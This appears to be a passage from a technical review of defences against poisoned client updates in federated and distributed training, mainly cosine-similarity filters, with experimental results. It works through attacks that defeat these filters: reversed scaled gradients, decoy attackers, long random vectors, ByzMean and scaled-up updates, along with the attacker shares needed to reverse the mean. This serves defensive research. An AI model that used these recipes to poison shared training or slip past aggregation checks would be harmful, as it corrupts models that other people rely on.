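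Charles and colleagues also found that the length of the mean update shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the number of clients, n, grew. The model gives the mean a squared length of S + 1/n, so this can hold only if S is far below 1/n. With 50 clients, S would be well under 0.02 and honest scores not much above 0.14, so a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude nearly all clients. When each client instead sent one gradient computed on all its data, the mean shrank only slightly as n grew, which suggests a larger S.

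The wide spread that Li and colleagues saw in single gradients doesn't fit the assumption of isotropic noise. Under that assumption, the cosine between two honest clients is about S/(S + 1) and should hardly vary when there are many thousands of parameters. Large negative values suggest that much of the noise lies along a few directions. If half of its variance lay along one direction and the rest were spread over millions, the cosine between two unrelated deviations would have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as for isotropic noise in four dimensions.

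*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) also found evidence of concentrated noise. In successive updates of a language model with 51 million parameters, the variation of the noise between directions was hundreds of times what isotropic noise would produce. The paper compared updates over time in single training runs, not updates from different clients. It attributes the pattern to Adam, a widely used optimizer that scales each parameter's step separately. Belilovsky and colleagues likewise find that the optimizer shapes the noise, and that some optimizers spread it more evenly across directions.

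Concentrated noise keeps typical scores close to the formulas' values but makes individual scores vary more. If the noise has an effective dimension of 1,000, the standard deviation of a score is about 0.03. At S = 0.01, the gap of 0.055 between an honest client and pure noise is then less than two standard deviations, so even an adaptive cut-off would often misclassify gradients.

### Does direction stop working near convergence?

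The estimate by Che and colleagues that about half of all clients, honest or malicious, score below zero near convergence rests on four assumptions:

- All updates shrink towards zero as the model converges.
- Honest updates become random vectors with a mean of zero.
- Attackers keep their updates about as long as honest ones.
- The server has no clean data or trusted model with which to check anyone.

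For cosine similarity, only the second assumption matters, because shrinking every update by the same factor changes no cosine. The direction loses its information when the common signal disappears (S = 0). Updates also don't always shrink. In an experiment with two clients, *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) found that when their data conflicted, the average update went to zero while the clients' own updates stopped shrinking and even grew.

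At S = 0 the scores can't separate honest clients from attackers, but self-inclusion gives each of 50 clients a score of about 0.14. If the noise is isotropic, as Che and colleagues assume, chance moves that score by only 0.001 in a model with a million parameters, so practically no client would score below zero. The filter would admit everyone, whereas Che and colleagues estimate that it would discard half of the honest clients in every round.

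The estimate would be right if the server compared each client's gradient with the mean of the other clients' gradients. It could also be more accurate if the noise were strongly concentrated in a few directions. In the example with half the variance along one direction, roughly a third of 50 honest clients would score below zero even when the mean includes their own gradients. As the number of clients grows, each one's share of the mean shrinks and this fraction approaches one half.

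Real training may not reach S = 0. In the language-model runs that Aach and colleagues measured, the noise scale of well-tuned runs ended between half a million and a million tokens. A client using 10,000 tokens per gradient would then still have an S of 0.01 to 0.02. If the noise were isotropic, an adaptive cut-off could still exclude a random vector at that S, but a cut-off at zero would already be useless. With smaller batches or concentrated noise, the adaptive cut-off would fail sooner.

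Che and colleagues found that Multi-Krum, a defence that selects updates by distance, can weaken as training goes on. When 20% of clients were malicious and trained on wrong labels, the defence collapsed after about 20 rounds, and the attack's success rate averaged 42% over the next 30. They didn't test a cosine filter or establish that the lost signal caused the collapse.

Near convergence, an attacker can push the model towards a chosen goal and still score as well as random noise. At S = 0, any single vector that is as long as an honest gradient and unrelated to the other updates scores 1/√n. If the attacker sends the same vector every round, its pushes add up, while the honest noise partly cancels. With equal step sizes, the accumulated push becomes as long as the accumulated noise after about n rounds, or 50 rounds for 50 clients, unless the honest gradients begin to pull the model back.

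## How well do these filters stop noise and other simple attacks in experiments?

In 2019 Muñoz-González and colleagues tested Adaptive Federated Averaging on recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and ten kinds of object in small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and on detecting spam e-mail (Spambase). They used 10 or 100 clients, 30% of them bad, and repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data.

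The experimental conditions suited the filter. Every client held an equal, randomly drawn share of the data and made ten training passes over it before sending its model. On MNIST with 10 clients, that is about 250 local steps, enough to average out much of the random error that makes honest clients' models differ.

The bad clients used one of three attacks:

- Gaussian vectors: the client adds a random number with a standard deviation of 20 to every parameter of the old model and sends the result.
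- Wrong labels: the client trains normally, but with all its examples labelled as class 0.
- Noisy inputs: the client adds a random number between −1.4 and 1.4 to every pixel, where pixels run from −1 to 1, and cuts the result back to that range. On Spambase, it flips 30% of the features, each of which records whether an e-mail contains a certain word.

With 100 clients, the test errors in per cent were:

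| Dataset | Rule | No attack | Gaussian vectors | Wrong labels | Noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain average | 3.86 | 89.70 | 90.20 | 4.81 |
| MNIST | Filter | 3.82 | 4.03 | 3.98 | 3.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain average | 16.96 | 89.55 | 48.46 | 18.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Filter | 15.72 | 16.08 | 15.99 | 17.48 |
| Spambase | Plain average | 6.94 | 44.64 | 11.75 | 7.86 |
| Spambase | Filter | 6.89 | 7.55 | 7.06 | 7.06 |
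| CIFAR-10 | Plain average | 35.84 | 90.00 | 80.21 | 35.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Filter | 35.66 | 36.83 | 37.42 | 35.68 |

Under Gaussian vectors, the plain average learned nothing on the three image tasks. Its error was about 90%, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. The filter kept the error on CIFAR-10 to 36.83%. Across all four datasets and both group sizes, no attack raised the filter's error by more than 1.8 percentage points over its error without an attack.

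Wrong labels could do as much harm as noise. On MNIST, the plain average ended with a 90.20% error in all ten splits. A model that classifies every image as a zero would have the same error, since 980 of the 10,000 test images are zeros.

The filter also usually did better than two other rules, Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each parameter separately. When 3 of 10 clients used wrong labels on MNIST, the error was 79% for Multi-Krum, 12% for the median and 3% for the filter. Across 32 combinations of dataset, group size and scenario, the filter was significantly better than Multi-Krum in 25 and worse in 1, and significantly better than the median in 20 and worse in 2.

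With 10 clients and no attack, the filter did slightly worse than the plain average on every dataset, by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10. With 100 clients the gap disappeared, probably because the filter sometimes drops an honest client, which removes a tenth of the data when there are 10 clients but only a hundredth when there are 100.

### Why the Gaussian vectors were easy to catch

The MNIST network has about 535,000 parameters, so a random vector with a standard deviation of 20 per entry has a length of about 14,600. With common initialization methods, an honest model of that shape starts with a length between 15 and 40. If three of the ten clients send such random vectors, the mean is almost pure noise. Each attacker scores about 0.58 because its vector supplies a third of the noise's squared length, while the honest clients score below 0.02.

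The attackers therefore have the high scores. Adaptive Federated Averaging removes them with its check for high scores, whose first cut-off would be about 0.53. A rule that excludes only low scores, such as Secure-CHG's cut-off at zero, would have kept all three attackers.

A cap on length would also have contained vectors hundreds of times longer than an honest model. The experiment shows that the filter handles gross outliers, but it doesn't test noise of about the same length as an honest update. The filter also compared whole models, so its score depended on distance as well as direction. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that less aggressive attacks could still get through.

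### Blocking a client and protecting the model

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Spambase, the server blocked every bad client under all three attacks, usually within ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, it blocked these shares:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | 10 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian vectors | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong labels | 90% | 100% |
| Noisy images | 20% | 2.7% |

Over the ten splits, the server blocked 8 of 300 clients with noisy images (2.7%). Even so, the filter's error with 100 clients was 35.68%, almost the same as the 35.66% without an attack.

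That accuracy is little evidence that the filter helped, because the unprotected average did just as well. Its error was 35.93% with the noisy clients and 35.84% without them. With 10 clients, the figures were 30.01% and 30.11%. The noisy clients still had correct labels, so their models may have remained useful. On MNIST with 10 clients, the same kind of noise raised the unprotected average's error from 2.56% to 3.79%. With the filter, the server blocked every noisy client and the error was 3.04%.

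The 2.7% detection rate on CIFAR-10 is useless to an operator who wants to find broken cameras or refuse payment for bad data, but missing a harmless client doesn't matter if the operator only needs an accurate model.

The server blocks a client only after repeatedly excluding it, so it may have dropped some noisy clients from individual rounds without ever blocking them. The published rates cover only blocked bad clients and don't include honest clients that the server blocked by mistake.

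### What noise does without a filter

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, measured the damage to a plain average when 10 of 50 clients attack. All clients had IID data, and the honest ones sent a single gradient per round. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 per parameter. The figures are the best test accuracy that each run reached, in per cent, so the final models may have been worse:

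| Task | No attack | Random vector | Added noise | Reversed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.23 | 84.84 | 90.48 | 98.42 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.51 | 69.88 | 31.83 | 86.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.16 | 44.53 | 46.34 | 79.63 |
| AG News | 89.36 | 28.18 | 28.41 | 84.18 |

AG News consists of news articles on four topics, so 28% is barely better than guessing.

Noise did far more harm than reversed gradients here because the noise vectors were so long. The CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters, which gives each noise vector a norm of about 1,700. Including an honest gradient in the attack made little difference on CIFAR-10 and AG News, presumably because the noise was so much larger. The two noise attacks differ by 38 points on Fashion-MNIST, although by the same reasoning they should do equal damage. This gap suggests results under heavy noise vary a lot between runs.

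Distance-based rules performed well. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum reached 92.88% accuracy against random vectors and 92.81% against added noise, and it lost less than 0.1 point when there was no attack. In the 2019 tests, Multi-Krum had 53% error on CIFAR-10 with 10 clients and no attack, compared with 30% for the plain average. The two studies used different training setups, but the gap makes the filter's better results than Multi-Krum in 2019 less convincing.

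Xu and colleagues' defence, SignGuard, removes gradients of unusual length and clusters the rest by their shares of positive and negative entries. One variant also uses cosine similarity in the clustering, but they did not test a filter based on cosine similarity to the current mean. Against noise on CIFAR-10, adding cosine similarity lowered accuracy from 92.78% to 92.51% for random vectors and from 92.52% to 91.38% for added noise. Against reversed gradients, it raised accuracy from 88.61% to 92.48% and cut the share of malicious gradients admitted from 39% to 10%. Reversing a gradient leaves its length unchanged and hardly alters the balance of signs when about half the entries are positive, so direction supplies information that the other tests lack.

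### The benchmark of 2025

Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Among the eight attacks that tamper with the update itself, Gaussian vectors did the most damage on CIFAR-10, reducing accuracy averaged over all defences from 71.2% to 50.3%. The most damaging crafted attack reduced it to 50.5%. On MNIST, Gaussian vectors reduced the average from 95.1% to 66.5%, but six of the other seven attacks did more damage.

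The average is low partly because some defences are not suited to stopping this attack. Zhang and colleagues point to defences that look for outliers without using a robust statistic or another reliable reference. One of them is FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients whose past updates resemble one another, on the assumption that colluding attackers behave alike. Independent random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so by this measure they look like updates from honest clients with varied data.

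The benchmark included four defences that use cosine similarity, but none that compares each client with the mean of the current round. Their average accuracies under attacks on the update, in per cent, were:

| Defence | What it compares | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Each client with the server's trusted update | 92.0 | 72.0 |
| FLAME | Pairs of clients; it also caps length and adds noise | 76.6 | 67.4 |
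| FoolsGold | Pairs of clients, over many rounds | 70.3 | Did not run |
| DeepSight | Pairs of clients, along with other features | 66.3 | 52.9 |
| Norm clipping | No comparison; it caps length | 77.9 | 65.4 |
| Plain average | No comparison | 62.4 | 57.2 |

(DeepSight's CIFAR-10 figure covers the three of four settings in which it ran.)

These figures average over crafted attacks and noise, so they don't show how any one defence did against noise alone. Using cosine similarity did not guarantee a good result. FLTrust came first on both datasets with the help of clean data on the server, but DeepSight did worse than the plain average on CIFAR-10. A cap on length, which ignores direction, slightly outperformed FLAME on MNIST.

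Adding attackers lowered accuracy less when they sent noise than when they reversed their gradients. When Zhang and colleagues raised the attackers' share from 10% to 48% on MNIST, accuracy fell by 15% under Gaussian noise and by 35% under sign flipping, which reverses gradients. Independent noise vectors partly cancel one another, whereas reversed gradients all push the model in the same direction.

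Kritharakis and colleagues used noise with a nonzero mean, which cancels less well than zero-mean noise. Two such vectors have a cosine of about 0.06, some 60 times the chance variation in a model with a million parameters. Their defence ranks clients by the loss of their models on trusted data. With ten clients on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it outperformed the plain average, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum, but they did not compare it with a cosine filter.

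### Tests on language models

In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared defences while clients jointly adapted two small language models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, to sort texts by topic. Clients trained only small matrices added to the models. FoolsGold and FLTrust beat Multi-Krum in all four combinations of model and dataset. The gap was largest for Qwen-2.5 on questions from Yahoo! Answers, where accuracy was 60.4% with FoolsGold, 56.5% with FLTrust and 54.1% with Multi-Krum. The paper's own defence did best, with 61.1%.

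This is evidence for two cosine-based defences, but again neither uses the current mean as its reference. The attackers also sent crafted updates within a length limit rather than noise. The comparison doesn't include an unprotected average, so it is hard to judge how dangerous the attack was.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) tested noise in a different kind of training. When a model is too large for one machine, engineers can divide its layers into stages and give each stage to different machines. Each stage sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the next stage, which sends back gradients that describe how the loss depends on those activations. These activations and gradients are not the client updates that a server averages in federated learning, so the experiment offers only indirect evidence about federated filters.

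The main tests used a version of Llama 3 with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 machines. A quarter of the machines at each stage were malicious, and a quarter of those attacked at any one time. Without any defence, the final loss was:

| What attackers send | Attack on activations | Attack on gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Honest values (no attack) | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Random vector | 7.78 | 9.60 |
| Honest vector plus noise | 3.89 | 10.81 |
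| "Invisible" noise | 7.68 | 4.18 |

Invisible noise consists of random values scaled to the natural spread of the honest ones. When applied to gradients, it raises the loss from 3.82 to 4.18. This is a substantial loss of quality, since perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, rises from 46 to 65. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, and it is small compared with the collapse that the same attack causes when applied to activations.

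Added noise has the reverse effect, barely mattering on activations but ruining training on gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that activations are orders of magnitude larger than these gradients. If the added noise had the same absolute size in both cases, it would disturb an activation only slightly but overwhelm a gradient. They add that a corrupted activation affects every later stage and the whole backward pass, while a corrupted gradient affects only the earlier stages. This helps explain why invisible noise, which adapts to the size of its target, does more harm on activations.

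The defence compares each machine's output with a running average of past outputs, using four measures. None of them is cosine similarity by name, but one is a close relative. It standardises both vectors to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and takes the average squared difference between their entries. If each vector is standardised over its own entries, this equals

2 × (1 − r)

where r is the cosine between the two vectors after subtracting each one's mean. Like a cosine, it ignores length.

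Dolatabadi and colleagues tested the measures separately against a mixture of attacks, with three of the eight machines at each stage malicious. The measure that ignores length caught 75% of the attackers, and the final loss was 10.27. The average absolute difference, which responds to length, caught 89%, and the loss was 3.88. These detection rates are fairly close, but only the second model was usable, so the damage must have depended heavily on which attackers got through. All four measures together caught 92%, with a loss of 3.83.

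Attacks that the defence missed sometimes did little harm. On a larger model with 1.2 billion parameters, the full defence caught none of the machines that added noise to activations, but the loss was only 3.74, compared with 3.72 in a run where it caught every machine that sent random vectors. With 256 machines and the smaller model, it caught only 26% of those adding noise, and the loss was 3.98 instead of 3.90. The defence also missed every machine that reversed its gradients, and these machines raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.89. Each machine works on different text, so the directions of honest gradients may have varied too much for a reversed one to stand out.

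Another test replaced the running average with the mean of the current step, which the basic cosine filter uses as its reference. The attackers sent outdated activations rather than noise. The defence still flagged all the attackers, but 77% of its flags were on honest machines, and the loss rose from 3.83 to 6.25.

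## Can attackers take control of the mean they are compared with?

Attackers can set the direction of the mean by sending long enough updates, as the client that sent (−23, −4) did earlier. The scores then measure how closely the direction of each client's update matches the attackers' direction.

Suppose 40 honest clients each send the same gradient g, and 10 attackers each send −5g. The updates add up to 40g − 50g = −10g, so their mean is −0.2g. Each honest update has a cosine similarity of −1 with this mean, and each attacker's update has a similarity of 1. A cut-off at zero therefore keeps only the attackers, and the server uses −5g as its average, a step in the wrong direction 25 times longer than the −0.2g it would have used without the filter.

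Shorter attacks do no such harm:

| Each attacker sends | Mean of all 50 | Honest score | Attackers' score | Average after a cut-off at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −g | 0.6g | 1 | −1 | g |
| −3g | 0.2g | 1 | −1 | g |
| −5g | −0.2g | −1 | 1 | −5g |

The filter works perfectly until the attackers' gradients are four times as long as the honest ones, and beyond that it does the opposite of what it should. Li and colleagues give the general condition. If M of K clients send the honest mean multiplied by −ε, the overall mean reverses when

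ε > K/M − 1

A single attacker among 50 clients therefore needs a gradient more than 49 times as long as an honest one. Statisticians describe this weakness with the breakdown point, the share of bad values an estimate can tolerate before they can move it without limit. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024), in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, note that the mean has a breakdown point of 0. A filter that scores clients against the mean has the same weakness unless something else limits the length of the updates.

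The scores in the example are exactly 1 and −1 only because the honest gradients are identical. When the signal-to-noise ratio is S = 1 and attackers send the true gradient multiplied by −5, honest clients score about −0.54 and attackers about 0.85, so a cut-off at zero still excludes every honest client.

This is a problem for Secure-CHG, whose first filter works this way. Che and colleagues describe a negative score as "reliably signifying" an attempt to oppose the majority, but in the example the clients with negative scores are the majority. Secure-CHG has later checks, but only the attackers would get through the first filter to reach them. One of these checks multiplies each client's gradient by its reported loss and rates the client by how close the result is to the average of these vectors, which attackers can also shift.

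There is some experimental evidence that attackers can have the highest scores. In a test of *CosDefense*, the method in *Secure Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering* (2023), attackers who sent reversed multiples of the honest mean scored much higher than honest clients. CosDefense compares the last layer of each client's update with the previous global model rather than the current mean, so the experiment doesn't directly test the calculation above.

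### Checking for scores that are too high

In Adaptive Federated Averaging, the server checks for unusually high scores when the mean score is above the median. Muñoz-González and colleagues expect this to happen when attackers collude and don't try to hide. In the example, the median score is −1, the mean is −0.6 and the standard deviation σ is 0.8. With ξ = 2, the cut-off is −1 + 2 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the server removes all ten attackers.

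With ξ = 2.5, the cut-off would be exactly 1, and the rule would keep the attackers because their score of 1 is not above it. The attackers' own scores enlarge the standard deviation, so whether the rule removes them depends on ξ, a setting that has nothing to do with the attack.

To see how large a group the rule can catch, suppose all honest clients have one score and all attackers have another, a distance D away. If the attackers' share is f, then

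σ = D√(f(1 − f))

As long as f is below one half, the median is the honest score, and the server flags the attackers only if D is more than ξσ. D cancels, which leaves ξ√(f(1 − f)) < 1. The limits are:

| Multiple of σ | Share of attackers the rule can flag |
|---|---|
| 2 | Any share below 50% |
| 2.5 | Below 20% |
| 3 | Below about 12.7% |
| 3.5 | Below about 9.0% |

A three-standard-deviation rule can therefore flag six attackers among 50 clients but not seven, however extreme their scores are. The same limit applies to groups with unusually low scores. A cut-off based on the median absolute deviation avoids this limit, but only if it also checks for high scores.

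The starting value of ξ = 2 looks ideal because it can catch any minority, but that holds only if the honest scores are identical. Real honest scores vary, which enlarges σ further. The attackers also pull the median towards their side of the honest scores. If honest scores follow a normal distribution, the rule with ξ = 2 catches a group of attackers only when the standard deviation of the honest scores is small compared with the gap between the two groups:

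| Attackers' share | Largest honest spread, as a share of the gap |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 11% |
| 40% | 2% |

A spread of 0.03 is plausible when gradient noise is concentrated in relatively few directions. That would be enough to hide a group making up 40% of the clients, even if its scores were a full point higher than the honest clients' scores.

### Using decoys

Attackers can also exploit the rise in ξ after each pass. Suppose 75 of 100 clients are honest and send g. Five attackers act as decoys and send −10g. The other 20 also send −10g, but each adds a vector perpendicular to g and 49 times its length. These 20 work in pairs whose perpendicular parts cancel in the mean.

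The mean of all 100 updates is −1.75g. Honest clients score −1, the decoys score 1, and the other 20 attackers score only 0.2 because most of their length is perpendicular to the mean. The standard deviation is 0.61, so the first cut-off is −1 + 2 × 0.61 = 0.22. The server removes the decoys and keeps the other attackers.

In the second pass, the mean is (75g − 200g)/95, or about −1.3g. The remaining clients' scores haven't changed, but ξ is now 2.5 and the cut-off is again 0.22, so the server removes nobody else and adopts a reversed average. If all 25 attackers had sent updates like those of the 20 that remain, the server would have removed them all in the first pass.

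The server would eventually block attackers who acted as decoys in every round. But the attackers can take turns, so each is excluded in only one round out of five and keeps a good record. The trick requires updates 50 times as long as an honest one, which a cap on length would prevent. It also assumes that the server compares updates, whereas the published algorithm compares whole models.

### Long random vectors

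The 2019 tests with Gaussian vectors showed that attackers can dominate the mean without agreeing on a direction. If f attackers (f is a number here, not a share) send independent random vectors of equal length, and these are long enough that the honest updates hardly affect the mean, each attacker's cosine similarity with the mean is about 1/√f.

Ten such attackers each score about 0.32. If S = 1 and the noise vectors are 1,000 times as long as an honest gradient, 40 honest clients each score only about 0.006.

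A cut-off at zero would probably exclude nobody, and the mean would be a random vector about 63 times as long as an honest gradient. A cut-off at the average score, about 0.07, would exclude every honest client, and the mean of the remaining ten noise vectors would be about 316 times as long as an honest gradient.

The check for high scores gives the same result as in the example with −5g, because 20% of the clients again form a separate group. With ξ = 2, the server removes all ten attackers. With ξ = 2.5, the cut-off falls almost exactly on the attackers' scores, so small random differences determine which of them stay.

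As Schroth and colleagues point out, pushes in random directions can cancel over several rounds, so a stronger attack keeps the same direction from round to round. If all ten attackers send the same long vector, each scores almost 1, and their combined push is √10 times as long as that of ten independent vectors of the same length.

### Choosing the mean exactly

Xu and colleagues describe an attack called ByzMean, which makes the mean equal to any vector the attackers choose. It extends the two-client collusion that Blanchard and colleagues described. One group of attackers sends the target vector t. The other group works out what it must send so that the mean of all the updates is t. With n clients, of whom m₁ attackers send the target and m₂ make up the difference, each member of the second group sends

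((n − m₁)t − sum of the honest updates) / m₂

The attackers need to know the sum of the honest updates. With 50 clients and two groups of five attackers, each attacker in the second group sends 9t − 8μ, where t is the target and μ is the mean of the 40 honest updates. If the honest clients all send g and the target is −g, each attacker in the second group sends −17g.

Xu and colleagues chose a subtler target, taken from an attack called A Little Is Enough. For each parameter, that attack subtracts a small multiple of the honest standard deviation, in this case 0.3, from the honest mean. When all ten attackers send this vector directly, the overall mean shifts by only 0.06 standard deviations. In ByzMean, the second group instead sends the honest mean minus 2.7 standard deviations, which shifts the overall mean by the full 0.3.

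The best test accuracy that each run reached, in per cent, was:

| Rule and attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 99.23 | 89.51 | 93.16 | 89.36 |
| Plain average, A Little Is Enough | 84.49 | 79.78 | 55.86 | 79.34 |
| Plain average, ByzMean | 31.98 | 16.31 | 17.18 | 25.05 |
| Trimmed mean, ByzMean | 58.87 | 62.66 | 30.13 | 37.51 |
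| Coordinate-wise median, ByzMean | 40.04 | 47.46 | 23.47 | 28.99 |
| Multi-Krum, ByzMean | 83.26 | 69.95 | 50.41 | 68.53 |
| Bulyan, ByzMean | 98.58 | 88.72 | 81.33 | 85.80 |
| SignGuard, ByzMean | 99.02 | 89.35 | 92.46 | 89.24 |

(The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging. Bulyan applies another robust rule, such as Krum, repeatedly.)

With a plain average, ByzMean did far more damage than A Little Is Enough alone. On AG News, accuracy fell to chance level for its four topics. Several robust rules that don't use the mean as a reference also did badly, so the attack's success isn't due only to its control of the mean.

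The experiment didn't include a filter that compares clients with the mean, but the model used earlier can estimate the scores. With S = 0.01, honest clients would score about 0.10, the attackers who send the target 1.00, and the second group 0.88. Any cut-off that removes only low scores would remove honest clients first. With S = 1, honest clients would score 0.69 and the second group 0.60, so a cut-off between these scores could remove the second group and undo most of the shift.

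Adaptive Federated Averaging would do better at S = 0.01. Its first cut-off would be about 0.77, and it would remove all ten attackers. This again assumes that honest scores vary little and that the attackers haven't designed their vectors to avoid the high-score check.

A loose limit on length wouldn't stop this version of ByzMean, because the second group's updates are only about 2.7 times as long as honest ones when S is low. SignGuard allows up to three times the median length before its other checks. On CIFAR-10, SignGuard still excluded every malicious gradient and admitted 96% of the honest ones, so it probably detected the attackers by their unusual balance of positive and negative entries.

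### Scaling up an update that already passes

An attacker can also do damage without reversing the mean, by sending a very long gradient in the same direction as everyone else's. If 49 clients send g and one sends 1,000g, all 50 gradients have a cosine similarity of 1 with the mean, so no cut-off on the cosine can detect the attack. The mean is about 21g, so the server takes a step about 21 times longer than it should and may jump past the minimum of the loss.

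*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) already observed that comparing updates by cosine similarity doesn't expose a scaled-up malicious update. An attacker who multiplies an update by the number of clients cancels the division in the average, so the update has its full effect on the shared model. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023) proposes the same approach against the ShieldFL defence, which filters models by cosine similarity. There, the attacker multiplies its model by a number usually larger than the number of clients.

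Li and colleagues measured the effect on a defence that groups clients by the cosines between pairs of updates and averages the largest group. They compared it with their own version, which first shortens any update longer than the median of past lengths. Five of 20 clients were malicious, and all clients had IID data. The test accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Single gradients, not clipped | Single gradients, clipped | 50 local steps, not clipped | 50 local steps, clipped |
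|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.80 | 81.58 | 80.15 | 79.71 |
| Honest mean × −0.5 | 79.64 | 80.34 | 77.74 | 78.80 |
| Honest mean × −100 | 10.00 | 81.32 | 10.00 | 78.44 |
| Added noise, mean 0.1 | 10.00 | 73.89 | 10.00 | 78.82 |

An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. The two versions differ only in clipping, so length must have made the last two attacks so destructive. With five attackers among 20 clients, the mean reverses when ε is above 3. The attack at −0.5 (ε = 0.5) is well below that threshold, and the one at −100 (ε = 100) is far above it.

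A filter that protects its reference from long updates can still let them dominate the result. In the design by Lesaignoux and colleagues, the server uses the rescaled updates only for the reference and the scores, then restores each accepted update's original length before averaging. Their protocol proves that the server used the length the client committed to, but it describes no cap on that length beyond the range of numbers its arithmetic can handle. A single accepted client could therefore dominate the average.

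### What happens if every update has the same length?

If the server scales all updates to length 1 and uses the scaled updates for both the reference and the final average, attackers gain nothing by sending longer updates. In the example with −5g, the attackers' updates become −g, the mean becomes 0.6g, and the filter excludes the attackers. The second group in ByzMean also loses the extra length it needs.

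Attackers can still reverse the mean if they coordinate, because honest updates partly cancel one another. After scaling, the part of an honest update along the true gradient has a length of

a = √(S / (S + 1))

The attackers can spend their whole length on the opposite direction. If their share is f, the honest clients contribute (1 − f)a along the true gradient and the attackers contribute −f. The mean therefore points away from the true gradient when

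f > a / (1 + a)

At S = 1, a is 0.71 and the attackers need a share of 41%. At S = 0.01, a is 0.10 and they need 9%, or five clients out of 50. Attackers who send unscaled updates of the same length as the honest ones need exactly the same share, so scaling doesn't create this weakness.

Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning Employing Normalized Gradients on Non-IID Datasets*, arrive at the same limit from the other side. They study a server that averages scaled gradients without filtering them, and prove that training converges if

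(2 − θ²/2) × honest share > 1

Here θ is the greatest distance between a client's scaled gradient and the scaled true gradient. For two vectors of length 1 separated by a distance θ, θ²/2 equals 1 minus their cosine. If a is that cosine, the condition is that the attackers' share must be below a/(1 + a). In the analysis, honest gradients differ because the clients hold different data. Each client uses its full dataset, so there is no sampling noise. The same formula covers differences caused by either the clients' data or sampling noise.

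A reversed mean doesn't immediately give honest clients negative scores, because each client's own update is part of the mean. With n clients, an honest client's inner product with the mean is

a((1 − f)a − f) + (1 − a²)/n

The last term comes from self-inclusion and is always positive. For 50 clients, three things happen at different shares of attackers:

| S | The mean reverses | Attackers outscore honest clients | Honest scores fall below zero |
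|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.8% | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| 1 | 41.4% | 41.8% | 42.2% |
| 0.1 | 23.2% | 24.2% | 27.8% |
| 0.01 | 9.0% | 10.7% | 27.1% |

When S is high, the three shares are almost equal. At S = 0.01, the mean points the wrong way over a wide range in which every honest client still has a positive score. With ten attackers among 50 clients, for example, honest clients score 0.04 and attackers 0.69. A cut-off at zero excludes nobody and leaves the mean reversed, while a cut-off at the average score, about 0.17, excludes all the honest clients.

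Lesaignoux and colleagues offer an optional weighting that would make this worse. It gives an accepted client with score c a weight of 1/(1 − c), so clients closest to the reference count most. In the same example, if the server accepts everyone, each attacker has a weight of 3.2 and each honest client 1.05, which raises the ten attackers' share of the total weight from 20% to 44%.

The experiments used the basic version without this weighting, and accuracy stayed close to normal with up to 40% of clients malicious. The six attacks tested didn't include ByzMean or a scaled-up reversal. S has to be above 0.8 to keep the mean from reversing when 40% of clients push directly against the true gradient. S was plausibly that high in these tests because each client trained on all its data before sending anything, but a client that sends a single gradient from a small batch may fall far short of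 0.8.

These limits assume that attackers know the direction of the true gradient. They can estimate it from honest updates or their own data, but if the estimate is poor, only part of their shared vector's length opposes the true gradient. If that vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the opposite of the true gradient, the share of attackers needed at S = 0.01 rises from 9% to 17%. Honest clients can also raise this share by reducing their noise. If 50 local steps increase S from 0.1 to 5, the share rises from 23% to 48%.

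An attacker's share of the mean can also depend on dataset size rather than the number of clients it controls. Zuo and colleagues weight each client by the size of its dataset, as Adaptive Federated Averaging does. If the server relies on the sizes clients report, an attacker can gain influence by claiming to have more data, even when every update has the same length.

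## How much harm can an attacker do at an angle the filter accepts?

Attackers who barely change the mean can still send updates that pass the filter. How much damage those updates do depends on what a passing score guarantees about the loss.

### When a step lowers the loss

Analyses of gradient descent usually assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. Xu and colleagues assume this too. If G is the true gradient, a the server's aggregate and η the learning rate, smoothness gives

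new loss ≤ old loss − η (G · a) + (L/2) η² ‖a‖²

The second term on the right lowers the loss if a has a positive inner product with G. The third is the cost of curvature, which shrinks faster than the second as the step gets shorter. The loss must therefore fall if the angle θ between a and G is below 90 degrees and

η < 2 ‖G‖ cos θ / (L ‖a‖)

With the best learning rate, the guaranteed drop is ‖G‖² cos² θ / (2L). An aggregate 60 degrees from the true gradient still guarantees a quarter of the drop that the true gradient would, but only if the server shortens its step. If a is as long as G and the server keeps η = 1/L, the best rate for an exact gradient, no drop is guaranteed at 60 degrees.

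In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) judged whether a rule was robust by the sign of this inner product. They argued that bounding the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean isn't enough, because the true gradient shrinks as training converges and an error of fixed length can eventually outweigh it.

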